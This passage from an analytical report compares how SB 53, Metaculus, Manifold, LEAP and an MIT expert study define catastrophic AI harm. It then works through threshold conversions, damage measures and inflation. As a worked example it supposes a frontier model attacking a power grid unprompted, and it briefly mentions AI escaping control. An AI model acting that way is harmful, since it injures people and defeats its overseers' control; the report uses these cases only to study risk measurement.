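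The measure has two limitations for a policymaker. First, it measures the value of the answer to the question, which comes years later, but an official has to work with today's forecast. A forecast of 90% would be very informative to someone who had assumed 10%, even if the eventual Yes then surprised nobody. Second, it counts changes of belief whether or not they affect a decision. An official who would buy the same stockpile at 2% and at 6% gains nothing practical from revising one estimate to the other. If a forecast is useful only when it affects a decision, SB 53's reporting duties are poor evidence of its value, because developers have to meet them whatever the forecast is. Better evidence would be an agency that changed a plan because of a forecast that used the law's threshold.

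### Forecasts about the law itself

The law's harm threshold is most clearly the right one to use when the decision is about the law itself. In SB 53's findings, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need more legislation. Two forecasts could help show when that time has come. Suppose forecasters gave a 20% chance that any AI system would cause harm above the threshold by 2030, and a 15% chance that a model below the law's computing cutoff would do so. Legislators would have good reason to think the law was missing most of the danger it was written to address. A different harm threshold would make these forecasts less useful, because the dispute is about the harm the legislature defined.

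Even then, legislators would need more than a single probability to decide what to do, because a 20% risk is an argument for a new rule only if the rule would reduce it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that forecasters also estimate how much each policy would lower the risk and what it would cost. For SB 53, forecasters would estimate the probability of harm above the threshold twice, once assuming the legislature extends the law to smaller developers and once assuming it doesn't.

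## Do shared figures make forecasts comparable across platforms?

A gap between two platforms' forecasts of AI disasters is rarely safe to treat as a disagreement about the risk. The questions currently differ in so many ways that two groups of forecasters can give very different probabilities without disagreeing about anything. If Metaculus, Manifold and an expert panel all adopted SB 53's figures, that would remove one of those differences, but the others would remain and some would become harder to spot.

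### What the existing questions count

On the LEAP question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, close to the experts' 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 35% for the general public.

Metaculus has two questions about events triggered by an AI malfunction before 2032. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, and the other at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, both in 2021 dollars. In November 2025, the site showed forecasts of 80% for the first and 40% for the second, alongside a related question from dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*. Manifold's $1 billion question has a separate price for each deadline from 2025 to 2030.

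The MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, instead used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The "Catastrophic" level starts above a million deaths or $100 billion, and also includes intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a collapse of democratic norms, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported that the highest probability of catastrophe for any one risk was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

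| Forecast | People | Money | One event or a total | Role of the AI | Deadline | Latest forecast found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion in damage | One event | The event is "AI-driven" | End of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% (May–June 2026) |
| Metaculus, 100 deaths | At least 100 deaths | At least $1 billion in economic damage, in 2021 dollars | One event | A malfunction precipitates it | Before 2032 | 80% (November 2025) |
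| Metaculus, 1,000 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths | At least $200 billion in economic damage, in 2021 dollars | One event | A malfunction precipitates it | Before 2032 | 40% (November 2025) |
| Manifold | Each death adds $10 million to the damage | $1 billion in total, generally excluding stock market swings | One event | Direct result of an advanced AI's decisions, actions or output | End of each year to 2030 | 71% by the end of 2030 (October 2025) |
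| MIT study | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion in property damage or financial loss | Harm over the whole period | Any of 24 risks, each with its own forecast | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk (late 2025) |

Among these forecasts, only LEAP's uses SB 53's figure of 50 people, and LEAP probably didn't take it from the law. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no reason for choosing 50 and doesn't mention SB 53, and the question's unit and dollar figure both differ from the law's.

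Some of the other figures already match, though. Metaculus and Manifold both use 100 deaths and $1 billion, since 100 deaths at $10 million each come to $1 billion. LEAP and the MIT study both use $100 billion. So we can check how much a shared figure helps make forecasts comparable without waiting for anyone to adopt SB 53's.

### One attack under seven definitions

Suppose a frontier model attacks a regional power grid without any human telling it to. Eight people die, 60 suffer serious injuries, and property damage totals $700 million.

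| Definition | Does the attack count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | 68 casualties, above the threshold of 50, although the damage is too low |
| SB 1047 | Yes | $700 million in damage, above the threshold of $500 million |
| LEAP | No | Only 8 deaths, and less than 1% of the required damage |
| Metaculus, 100 deaths | No | Only 8 deaths, and less than $1 billion in damage |
| Metaculus, 1,000 deaths | No | Far below both thresholds |
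| Manifold | No | $700 million + (8 × $10 million) = $780 million |
| MIT study | No | "Severe", one level below "Catastrophic" |

The attack meets both California definitions, SB 53's because of the number of casualties and SB 1047's because of the dollar value of the damage. If the 60 injured people had escaped unhurt, the attack would no longer meet SB 53's. If the damage had been $300 million, SB 1047 would cover the attack only if 68 casualties were "mass casualties", a term the bill leaves undefined. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which required 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, would not have covered the attack.

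An official who took any of the five forecasts as the probability of a catastrophe under California's definition would be using a number that excludes the power-grid attack with 68 casualties.

Would it help if all five switched to SB 53's figures? Suppose they adopted "more than 50" and "more than $1 billion" but changed nothing else, so that they still counted only deaths. There are still only eight deaths, and the damage is still $700 million, or $780 million by Manifold's method. Not one answer changes. Now suppose they also counted a serious injury the same as a death. The total becomes 68, and the attack counts under every definition. It even counts under Manifold's method of adding people and money together:

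$700 million + (68 × $10 million) = $1.38 billion

Whether this attack meets a threshold therefore depends on the unit, not the number. The number matters for other incidents. An accident that killed 70 people and damaged very little property would meet LEAP's threshold of 50 but not Metaculus' threshold of 100, and a shared figure would remove that difference.

The same accident can rank very differently on the MIT study's severity scale and under SB 53. On the study's scale, which MIT FutureTech published with the results, "Minor" harm is the second-lowest of five levels and includes moderate to severe injuries with no loss of life. The study's experts would apparently have had to choose that level for an accident that seriously injured 60 people but killed nobody and did no other serious harm. Under SB 53, the same 60 injuries are enough to exceed the threshold for catastrophic risk. The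 study's scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $40 billion disaster would have had to round up or down.

### When the figures match and the questions don't

The question from dschwarz and will_aldred had a $1 billion threshold, as did Metaculus' question about a malfunction that kills 100 people. The dschwarz and will_aldred question covered an infrastructure disaster in a G20 country widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it about a 1% chance, and it resolved No, while the malfunction question stood at 80%. Readers are unlikely to see a contradiction, because the cyberattack question's title makes it obvious that it is much narrower and had a much earlier deadline.

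The questions behind Manifold's 71% and Metaculus' 80% cover different incidents, but this is easier to miss because the thresholds look the same and the deadlines are only a year apart. Someone who saw the two forecasts together might reasonably conclude that two independent groups had reached similar views. If a criminal tells an AI agent to shut down a bank and leaves the planning to the agent, the result counts on Manifold, as the question's creator confirmed in an update. It probably wouldn't count as a malfunction on Metaculus, since the agent did what the criminal wanted. If a speech-recognition system mishears a pilot and two planes collide, killing 150 people, that sounds like an AI malfunction, but Manifold's question excludes simple, narrow-purpose models and names speech recognition as an example.

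The two groups might therefore disagree sharply about the risk but still give similar forecasts. For example, Metaculus forecasters might worry more about malfunctions, while Manifold's traders expect more harm from people who misuse AI.

Forecasts that use the same figures can also differ because they were made at different times or have different deadlines. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, recorded Metaculus' forecast for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion as 25% in October 2024. Thirteen months later it was 40%, with the same thresholds and deadline. Someone comparing the 2024 forecast with another site's forecast from late 2025 could easily mistake that 15-point change for a difference between the sites. Deadlines have an even larger effect. In October 2025 the price on Manifold's question was 8% for the end of that year and 71% for the end of 2030.

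### A comparison that doesn't need a shared figure

Two forecasts can sometimes be compared even when their thresholds share no figures. Metaculus' threshold is 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, and LEAP's is 50 deaths or $100 billion. A malfunction that meets Metaculus' threshold should therefore also meet LEAP's, as long as the two count damage in roughly the same way. For the same deadline, LEAP's probability should be at least as high as Metaculus'.

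LEAP's 62% is for 2050, but its respondents also estimated when the event would happen if it happened at all. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability for each date:

By 2031: 62% × 25% = about 16%

By 2035: 62% × 50% = 31%

Metaculus forecasters gave the more extreme event a 40% chance of happening before 2032. That is higher than the LEAP experts' probability of the less extreme event, even though the LEAP forecast covered about three more years. Multiplying medians is inexact, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The difference in thresholds can't explain it either, because it should make the Metaculus probability lower. Metaculus forecasters may be more pessimistic, views may have changed in the half-year between the two readings, or the two groups may have understood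 "damage" differently.

This comparison is more informative than the one between 71% and 80%, even though those questions share their figures and these don't. It works because LEAP's threshold is easier to meet for both deaths and dollars. The MIT study can't be compared with Metaculus' higher threshold in this way, because the study's death threshold is a thousand times higher but its dollar threshold is half as high. Its forecasts also cover 24 risks separately, and adding up the probabilities would count some disasters more than once. For example, a cyberattack by a model with dangerous capabilities could fall under at least two of the risks.

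News reports can also blur what a forecast covers. Axios introduced the study's result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions". The probability covers such an outcome, but it also covers losses of more than $100 billion even if nobody dies.

### Property damage and economic loss

Two questions with the same dollar figure can still count different losses, and the difference can be large. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, but the faulty update broke very little, and technicians could usually fix a machine by deleting a file. Most of the cost came from what people couldn't do in the meantime, such as board a flight or see a doctor.

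Suppose an AI agent had written the update and released it without human review. The British losses alone would exceed Metaculus' lower threshold of $1 billion in economic damage. The incident would probably meet Manifold's threshold too, since its examples include a cyberattack that causes a significant outage of a service like Gmail. The MIT study has separate ratings for property damage and financial loss, and its experts had to use whichever was worse. A loss of $2 billion counts as "Severe".

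Under SB 53, the lost business probably wouldn't count, because it is neither damage to property nor loss of property. That leaves the 8.5 million machines that crashed. To reach $1 billion, the damage would have to average

$1 billion ÷ 8.5 million machines = about $118 per machine

That is roughly what a company might pay for an hour or two of a technician's time. If repair costs count as damage to the machines, the outage could approach or even pass SB 53's threshold. But the total is close to zero if a machine that works again after someone deletes a file was never damaged. The law's text doesn't settle this, so two question writers could copy its wording exactly and still resolve their questions differently.

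The same difference could change the result for the attack on the power grid. If the blackout also cost businesses $2 billion in lost sales, the attack would meet Metaculus' lower threshold and probably Manifold's, even though the property damage would still be $700 million.

Questions on a single site can differ in this way. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which stood at 25% in May 2026, has a threshold of $100 million for 2026 and counts economic harm from market disruptions. Manifold's $1 billion question generally excludes swings in the stock market. An AI system that set off a brief crash could therefore meet the first question's damage criterion without adding to the total for the second.

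Even if everyone agreed on the losses, they might not agree that AI had caused them. A commenter on the $1 billion question suggested that the CrowdStrike outage might already qualify, if ChatGPT or something similar had written the faulty code. The question's creator replied that they would hesitate to blame the AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code.

### What makes one incident?

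SB 53 leaves "incident" undefined, and forecasting questions use several different rules for defining it. Suppose a navigation fault in a fleet of self-driving taxis causes four crashes a week for 30 weeks before anyone finds it, and each crash kills one person, for a total of 120 deaths.

Manifold's $1 billion question excludes cumulative damage from multiple incidents, so if each crash is an incident, the relevant number of deaths is one. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* counts harm within three days, which would usually mean one or two deaths. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* adds up deaths over time if the same AI problem caused them, so it would count all 120. Another Manifold question, about 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035, also adds up deaths from self-driving cars, even if the cars are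 safer than human drivers, as long as people blame the AI system for the deaths.

If all four questions switched to a threshold of 50 deaths, the taxi fault could exceed it under the rule about a common AI problem but fall far short under the three-day rule.

### Evidence from prediction markets

No study seems to have directly tested how well AI disaster forecasts agree when their wording matches. The closest evidence comes from real-money prediction markets. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, collected more than 100,000 events from ten such markets between 2018 and August 2025 and looked for contracts on different sites with the same payout.

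They first narrowed the possible pairs by topic and date, then used a language model to find the 20 contracts most similar to each one and compare their resolution rules. They also checked samples by hand. About 6% of events had a match or a close logical relation on another site. On the seven of ten sites where they could measure prices properly, the prices of equivalent contracts typically differed by 2–4% after trading costs, even when heavily traded.

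The language model and the human checker both missed a difference between two contracts on the highest temperature in New York City, one on Kalshi and one on Polymarket, two of the largest prediction markets. Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park, and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures, so the contracts could pay out differently on the same day. If people whose job is to find such differences can miss one even in a weather contract, a casual reader will probably miss the difference between "property damage" and "economic damage".

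The 2024 US presidential election had a similar mismatch, with far more money at stake. Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump depended on news networks calling the election, while Kalshi's depended on the inauguration. Each contract paid $1, and before election night the prices were about 3 cents apart on average, after trading costs, and as much as 7 cents apart for sustained periods. Gebele and Matthes attribute the gap to different rules, partly separate groups of traders and limits on arbitrage (buying on one market and selling on another to profit from the difference). They don't work out how much each contributed, so we can't tell from the election how much the different rules mattered by themselves. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Ng and colleagues that also found lasting price differences during that election, across four sites. It argues that people find it harder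 to coordinate around a probability when they can't tell which site has the real one. That is a problem for treating SB 53's figure as a focal point, since using the same threshold doesn't ensure that sites will arrive at the same probability.

Different rules can matter much more when an outcome is ambiguous. At the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the halftime show but had no microphone. Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether she would perform, and people had traded a combined total of more than $57 million on them, according to the law firm Steptoe. Polymarket initially resolved its contract as Yes, though traders disputed the result. Kalshi decided that the outcome was too ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, paying 26 cents to holders of Yes and 74 cents to holders of No, Fortune (2026) reported.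 The platforms reached different results even though everyone could see what had happened on stage, and after an AI disaster people may also disagree about the facts.

The typical gap of 2–4% is probably too optimistic for AI questions, because arbitrage does more to keep prices together on short contracts. Suppose Yes costs 60 cents on one market and No costs 36 cents on another. A trader can buy both for 96 cents and receive $1 whatever happens. That is an attractive return if the contracts resolve next week. If they resolve in five years, it comes to

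(1 ÷ 0.96)^(1/5) − 1 = about 0.8% a year

which is less than many savings accounts pay. On Metaculus there is nothing to buy or sell. Gebele and Matthes excluded it, along with Manifold, because forecasts on those sites don't reflect real financial risk.

Still, a gap of a few percentage points would be small compared with the differences between existing AI questions. If two sites used the same resolution criteria and deadline, a 20-point gap between their forecasts on the same day would be good evidence that their forecasters disagreed about the risk or had different incentives. If the questions shared only the figure, the same gap could arise because one counts a broken arm or a cancelled flight toward it and the other doesn't.

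## How much does the exact cutoff change the forecast?

If forecasters give a 20% chance to an AI incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, then on plausible assumptions they should give between 27% and 47% to one that causes more than $500 million. The answer depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they become larger. Researchers have measured this for cyber losses and terrorist attacks, but not for AI.

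### Converting a forecast from one threshold to another

In many kinds of disaster, the rate of events falls with their size in a regular pattern called a power law. Let λ(x) be the average number of events per year that do more harm than x. Then

λ(x) = C × x^(−α)

C is a constant that depends on how common such events are overall, and α is the tail exponent. A small α means a heavy tail, in which enormous events are not much rarer than large ones. When the threshold falls from x to half of x, the constant cancels out:

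λ(x/2) ÷ λ(x) = 2^α

Halving the threshold therefore multiplies the rate by 1.41 if α is 0.5, by 2 if α is 1, and by 2.83 if α is 1.5.

A forecasting question asks for an exceedance probability, which is the chance that at least one event above the threshold happens before the deadline. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the probability over t years is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

A forecast of 20% corresponds to λt = 0.223, or a little under a quarter of an event expected by the deadline. With α = 1, halving the threshold doubles that to 0.446, and the probability becomes 1 − exp(−0.446) = 36%. It doesn't reach 40% because some of the extra events happen in futures that already had one, and a question can resolve Yes only once. The whole conversion fits on one line:

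New probability = 1 − (1 − old probability)^(2^α)

A starting forecast of 20% becomes 27%, 36% or 47% with an exponent of 0.5, 1 or 1.5. For other changes of threshold, the 2 becomes the old threshold divided by the new one.

Since the rate and the time only appear multiplied together, lowering the threshold, which raises the rate, has the same effect as extending the deadline. With α = 1, a five-year question at $500 million should get the same forecast as a ten-year question at $1 billion.

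The conversion doesn't require a steady rate. If the rate rises as AI spreads, λt becomes the total number of events expected by the deadline, and halving the threshold still multiplies that total by 2^α, provided α stays the same. Uncertainty about the rate matters more. A forecaster might see a 20% chance that an AI system will escape control and do trillions of dollars of damage, and expect nothing serious otherwise. That forecaster's probability is 20% at both $1 billion and $500 million. More generally, for a given α, the less sure a forecaster is about the rate, the less the probability should change with the threshold, so the formula gives an upper limit on the change.

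### Exponents for cyber losses and terrorist attacks

For damage, the most relevant published tail exponent is probably the 0.74 estimated by Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, because their data include events on both sides of $1 billion. They used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that hit at least two organisations. The data also include four known catastrophes, among them the CrowdStrike outage. With this exponent, halving the threshold multiplies the rate by 1.67, so a 20% forecast at $1 billion becomes 31% at $500 million.

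Forecasts near the middle of the scale change the most. With the same exponent, 2% becomes 3% and 90% becomes 98%, but 53% becomes 72%.

Anyone looking up an exponent has to check whether it is for the tail or the probability density. Statisticians often report the density exponent, which is exactly one higher than the tail exponent. Henderson and colleagues report a density exponent of 1.74 and print it in an equation that needs the tail exponent, 0.74, although their result (events ten times larger are 5.5 times rarer) is right. Putting 1.74 into the conversion formula would give 53% instead of 31%.

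Other studies of cyber risk found similar or heavier tails. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated an exponent of 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per event. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024), a review, cites studies that put the exponent for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) got estimates that were mostly below 0.5. Its data are incomplete, because fewer than 3% of the initial 132,000 events had both a recorded loss and the necessary company details, and companies often don't disclose attacks. But the disagreement has little effect on the conversion. An exponent of 0.5 gives 27% and an exponent of 0.74 gives 31%, a smaller difference than most forecasters could justify.

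Deaths in terrorist attacks have a lighter tail, so the cutoff matters more. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. For attacks with at least ten deaths, they found a density exponent of 2.4, which means a tail exponent of 1.4. With that exponent, lowering the cutoff from 100 deaths to 50 multiplies the rate by 2.64 and raises a 20% forecast to 45%. International attacks, in which the attackers and their targets come from different countries, have a much heavier tail, with an exponent of about 0.93, so the same change raises a 20% forecast to 35%.

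Besides a power law, Clauset and Woodard fitted a log-normal and a stretched exponential to these deaths, and the data couldn't rule out either. The choice of curve matters a great deal for attacks as large as September 11, whose historical probability was 30% under the power law and 11% under the log-normal. It probably matters much less between 50 and 100 deaths, where there are plenty of attacks to fit and the curves nearly coincide.

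With the same exponent, changing "more than 50" deaths to "at least 50" barely changes the forecast. If the chance of more than 50 deaths is 20%, the chance of at least 50 is about 20.5%.

California's change from 100 casualties to 50 would have had a smaller effect than the terrorism figures suggest, because the damage limb stayed at $1 billion. Suppose half of the incidents that met the old threshold did so only through damage. Lowering the casualty figure does nothing to their rate, so the total grows by a factor of

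0.5 + (0.5 × 2.64) = 1.82

and a 20% forecast becomes 33%, not 45%. The increase would be smaller still if some of the incidents with 51 to 100 casualties had already qualified through damage.

### Would AI disasters follow the same pattern?

The exponents above describe terrorist attacks and incidents at insured companies, so they may not apply to AI. They are also based on slightly different measures from those in SB 53. The terrorism figure counts deaths but not injuries. Henderson and colleagues had no reliable figures for economic losses, so they used the number of victim organisations, which is only loosely related to losses. For example, CDK Global, a software supplier to car dealers, suffered one of the four catastrophes, but that incident ranked only seventh by number of victims.

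AI could plausibly have a heavier tail than either, because thousands of companies may rely on the same model and a single flaw could hit all of them at once. But people react to disasters as they happen, which makes the largest events rarer. Henderson and colleagues mention that during the NotPetya attack, companies that had escaped infection switched off their computers as word spread. Such reactions may come too late if an AI agent does most of its damage in minutes.

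The terrorism data give some reason to think that an exponent can stay stable as conditions change. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, yet the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) had earlier found that small and large attacks fit a single distribution. If AI incidents behave similarly, their rate could multiply while the conversion between thresholds stays roughly the same. They may not, because AI systems gain new abilities every few months, while terrorists used much the same weapons throughout the period.

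Existing records of AI incidents can't show how much the exact cutoff changes the forecast, because they rarely measure harm in deaths or dollars. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity from 1 to 5, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses those ratings only to rank incidents, since a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. Among the self-driving vehicle incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% are rated negligible or minor, and not even known fatal crashes are rated "severe". *RiskNet* (2026) finds that the number of news reports per incident follows a power law across 54,386 AI incidents, but that number measures publicity rather than harm.

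Existing forecasts provide some evidence about the exponent. Metaculus' two malfunction questions have the same deadline and differ mainly in their thresholds, with the second requiring ten times as many deaths or 200 times as much damage. In November 2025, the forecasts were 80% for the first and 40% for the second. Under the formula above, these correspond to 1.61 and 0.51 expected events, a ratio of 3.15. If deaths decide the outcome, the implied exponent is 0.5, because 10^0.5 is about 3.15. If damage decides it, the exponent is only about 0.2. With exponents that low, halving the threshold would raise a 20% forecast only to between 23% and 27%.

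So Metaculus forecasters seem to expect AI harms to have a heavier tail than terrorist attacks, and probably heavier than most cyber losses. Some may be thinking of scenarios extreme enough to exceed any of these thresholds. The two forecasts may also be inconsistent, since few people check one question against another.

Even with a doubtful exponent, the answer stays within about 20 points when the cutoff changes from $1 billion to $500 million. A forecast converted across a hundredfold gap doesn't mean much, because the result depends heavily on the exponent. With the cyber exponent of 0.74, a 1% chance of a $100 billion event corresponds to a 26% chance of a $1 billion event. With an exponent of 0.5 it corresponds to 10%, and with 1.5 the $1 billion event is practically certain.

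### What a Yes-or-No answer leaves out

A question with a $1 billion threshold resolves the same way for a loss of $990 million as for no loss, and the same way for a loss of $1.01 billion as for a loss of $1 trillion. A 2% difference in damage can therefore reverse which of two forecasters scores better. Suppose Ana gives the event a 60% chance and Ben gives it 5%. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If an AI incident costs $990 million, the question resolves No, and Ana scores 0.36 to Ben's 0.0025. If it costs $1.01 billion, the question resolves Yes, and Ana scores 0.16 to Ben's 0.90.

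A Yes doesn't record how far the damage exceeded the cutoff. With a tail exponent of 0.74, an incident that passes $1 billion has an 18% chance of passing $10 billion and a 3% chance of passing $100 billion. With an exponent of 1.4, those chances are 4% and less than 0.2%. We can't tell which exponent is right from even a long series of Yes answers.

This is a particular problem for anyone estimating an expected loss. Chen and Wang explain that a power law with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite mean, because the rare giant events contribute so much that the average never converges. Real losses have a ceiling because the world's wealth is finite, but the average then depends heavily on where that ceiling is. With an exponent of 0.74, the average loss among incidents above $1 billion is about $14 billion if the worst possible incident costs $1 trillion, and about $28 billion if it costs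 $10 trillion.

A crude question like this is useful because we can answer it without a precise estimate of the loss, unless the loss is close to $1 billion. For example, the answer is Yes whether a disaster cost $5 billion or $7 billion.

### Why disputes gather near the line

A small revision to a damage estimate can change a question's answer, as the ransomware attack on CDK in June 2024 shows. On June 28, Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated car dealers' losses at $944 million. Days later it raised the estimate to $1.02 billion, Quartz reported. With that 8% revision, the answer to "Will the attack cost more than $1 billion?" would have changed from No to Yes. The total could easily have changed again. The first estimate left out legal costs and any ransom, according to Motor1, while Quartz noted that dealers would recover some of the lost sales in the following weeks.

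The CrowdStrike outage was harder to place above or below $1 billion, because two estimates of its insured losses were ranges that included that figure. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the analytics firm CyberCube put insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion worldwide. The insurer Parametrix put them at $540 million to $1.08 billion for Fortune 500 companies.

To see what a resolver would face, suppose CyberCube's range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, and that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. (CyberCube may have meant something else by its range.) The middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, is

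√($400 million × $1,500 million) = about $775 million

and the chance that the true loss exceeded $1 billion comes to about 26%. A resolver who said No would probably be right, but would have roughly a one-in-four chance of being wrong. With a threshold of $500 million, the chance that the loss was above the line would be about 86%, so the resolver would say Yes with more confidence but still some doubt.

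The kind of loss counted also matters. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* cites Parametrix's estimate that direct losses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft were $5.4 billion. If a question counted those losses, there would be no dispute about whether the disruption met the cutoff.

A different threshold wouldn't avoid such cases, because they are a consequence of the power law itself. Suppose loss estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Any incident with a true cost between $500 million and $2 billion could then end up on the wrong side of a $1 billion line. Of all the incidents that cost more than $500 million, the share in that zone is

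1 − 4^(−α)

which is 64% for an exponent of 0.74. Most incidents large enough to matter are therefore also close enough to argue about. The share would be the same with a threshold of $100 million or $100 billion, as long as the estimates were equally inaccurate and the same exponent held. A higher threshold produces fewer disputes only because it produces fewer incidents.

Death counts are usually more accurate than damage estimates, though Clauset and Woodard note that official sources differ slightly on how many people died in New York on September 11. A difference that small would matter only in an incident with about 50 deaths. Serious injuries are probably harder to count consistently, since two hospitals might classify the same broken leg differently.

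### How many dollars per death?

The two limbs of a threshold imply an exchange rate between people and money. For SB 53 it is $20 million per casualty, and the same division for the LEAP and MIT thresholds gives:

LEAP: $100 billion ÷ 50 = $2 billion per death

MIT study: $100 billion ÷ 1 million = $100,000 per death

LEAP's rate is 20,000 times the MIT study's.

US agencies use their own rate, the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for analyses with a base year of 2025.

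Nobody seems to have calculated SB 53's $20 million figure, but it is close to the government's, at about 1.4 times as much. LEAP's rate is about 140 times the government's, and the MIT study's is about 1/140 of the government's.

The closeness of SB 53's rate to the Department of Transportation's is a little misleading, because the law counts a serious injury the same as a death. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives injuries separate values. Fifty-one deaths would come to $724 million, but if a serious injury is valued at a tenth of a death, 51 serious injuries would come to only $72 million. Either would meet the casualty threshold, while the damage threshold requires more than $1 billion.

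The exchange rate between damage and deaths determines whether an incident is likely to meet the damage threshold or the death threshold first. For example, a series of infrastructure failures of increasing size might each do $50 million of damage per death. This ratio is higher than SB 53's $20 million per casualty, so the failures would meet its damage threshold first, at about 20 deaths. The ratio is far lower than LEAP's $2 billion per death, so they would meet LEAP's death threshold first, at 50 deaths and $2.5 billion of damage. Under the MIT study's criteria, they would meet the damage threshold first, but only at 2,000 deaths and $100 billion of damage.

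In practice, LEAP's question is mostly about whether AI will kill 50 people in one event, because on past experience its dollar threshold would rarely make a difference. Henderson and colleagues estimate that cyber events with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion happen about once every 206 years. At that rate, the chance of one between LEAP's survey in mid-2026 and the end of 2050 is about 11%, even counting attacks that don't involve AI. The estimate is extremely uncertain, but it is far below the 62% that the median expert gave. Either the experts were mostly thinking of deaths, or they expect AI to make very expensive disasters much more common. The second is possible, since the infrastructure errors and cyberattacks they named most often to the Forecasting Research Institute could do great damage without killing 50 people.

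The MIT study's top level, by contrast, is usually easier to reach through damage than through deaths. At the government's value, a million deaths would come to $14.2 trillion, so a disaster can reach $100 billion in damage long before it kills close to a million people. Pandemics are the most likely exceptions, but even they usually cost far more than $100,000 per death, the ratio at which a disaster would reach both figures together. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also counts intangible harms, which have no obvious equivalent in deaths or dollars.

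A defender of these thresholds could say that comparing them in this way misses their purpose, which is to catch different kinds of disaster. A nerve agent can kill hundreds of people without damaging any buildings, and a cyberattack can destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment without hurting anyone. A law needs both thresholds to cover both disasters, and legislators can set each one at a level that seems terrible on its own. The text of SB 53 supports this reading because it keeps the two thresholds separate. If the legislature had wanted to put a dollar value on lives, it could have let casualties and damage add up, as Manifold's question does.

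This is a good answer to the complaint that SB 53 values a person at $20 million, or that the MIT researchers think a life is worth $100,000, but it doesn't help anyone interpret a forecast. If a question's damage threshold rose from $1 billion to $100 billion while its casualty threshold stayed at 50, most cyberattacks that killed nobody would no longer count, while most nerve-agent attacks still would. The probability could fall a long way even if the forecasters' view of AI hadn't changed.

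## What does inflation do to a fixed dollar threshold?

Inflation makes a fixed threshold of $1 billion easier to cross every year, because the same damage costs more. If inflation runs at 3% a year, a power station that costs $750 million to replace today will cost just over $1 billion in ten years. Destroying it would then cross the threshold, though it wouldn't now. The probability of a qualifying AI incident therefore rises even if AI becomes no more dangerous.

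### How fast the threshold erodes

If the yearly inflation rate is i, a fixed $1 billion will be worth this much in today's money after t years:

$1 billion ÷ (1 + i)^t

At 3% for ten years, that is $1 billion ÷ 1.344, or about $744 million. If losses follow a power law, the lower real threshold multiplies the rate of qualifying events by

(1 + i)^(αt)

where α is the tail exponent. After ten years at 3% this is 1.344^α, which comes to 1.24 with the exponent of 0.74 for cyber losses and 1.56 with an exponent of 1.5.

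A forecast for the whole ten years changes by less than that, because the threshold is above $744 million until the very end. If the danger is the same in every year, the number of qualifying events over the whole period grows by the average of the yearly effects:

((1 + i)^(αt) − 1) ÷ (αt × ln(1 + i))

With an exponent of 0.74, that is 1.12 for ten years. But AI may become more dangerous over time, in which case more of the risk would fall near the deadline, when the threshold is lowest in real terms. The table starts from a 20% forecast for a threshold that rises with inflation and shows the forecast if the threshold stays at $1 billion.

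| Time to deadline | Value of $1 billion at the deadline, in today's money | Forecast if the risk is the same every year | Forecast if all the risk comes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $943 million | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| 5 years | $863 million | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| 10 years | $744 million | 22.1% | 24.2% |
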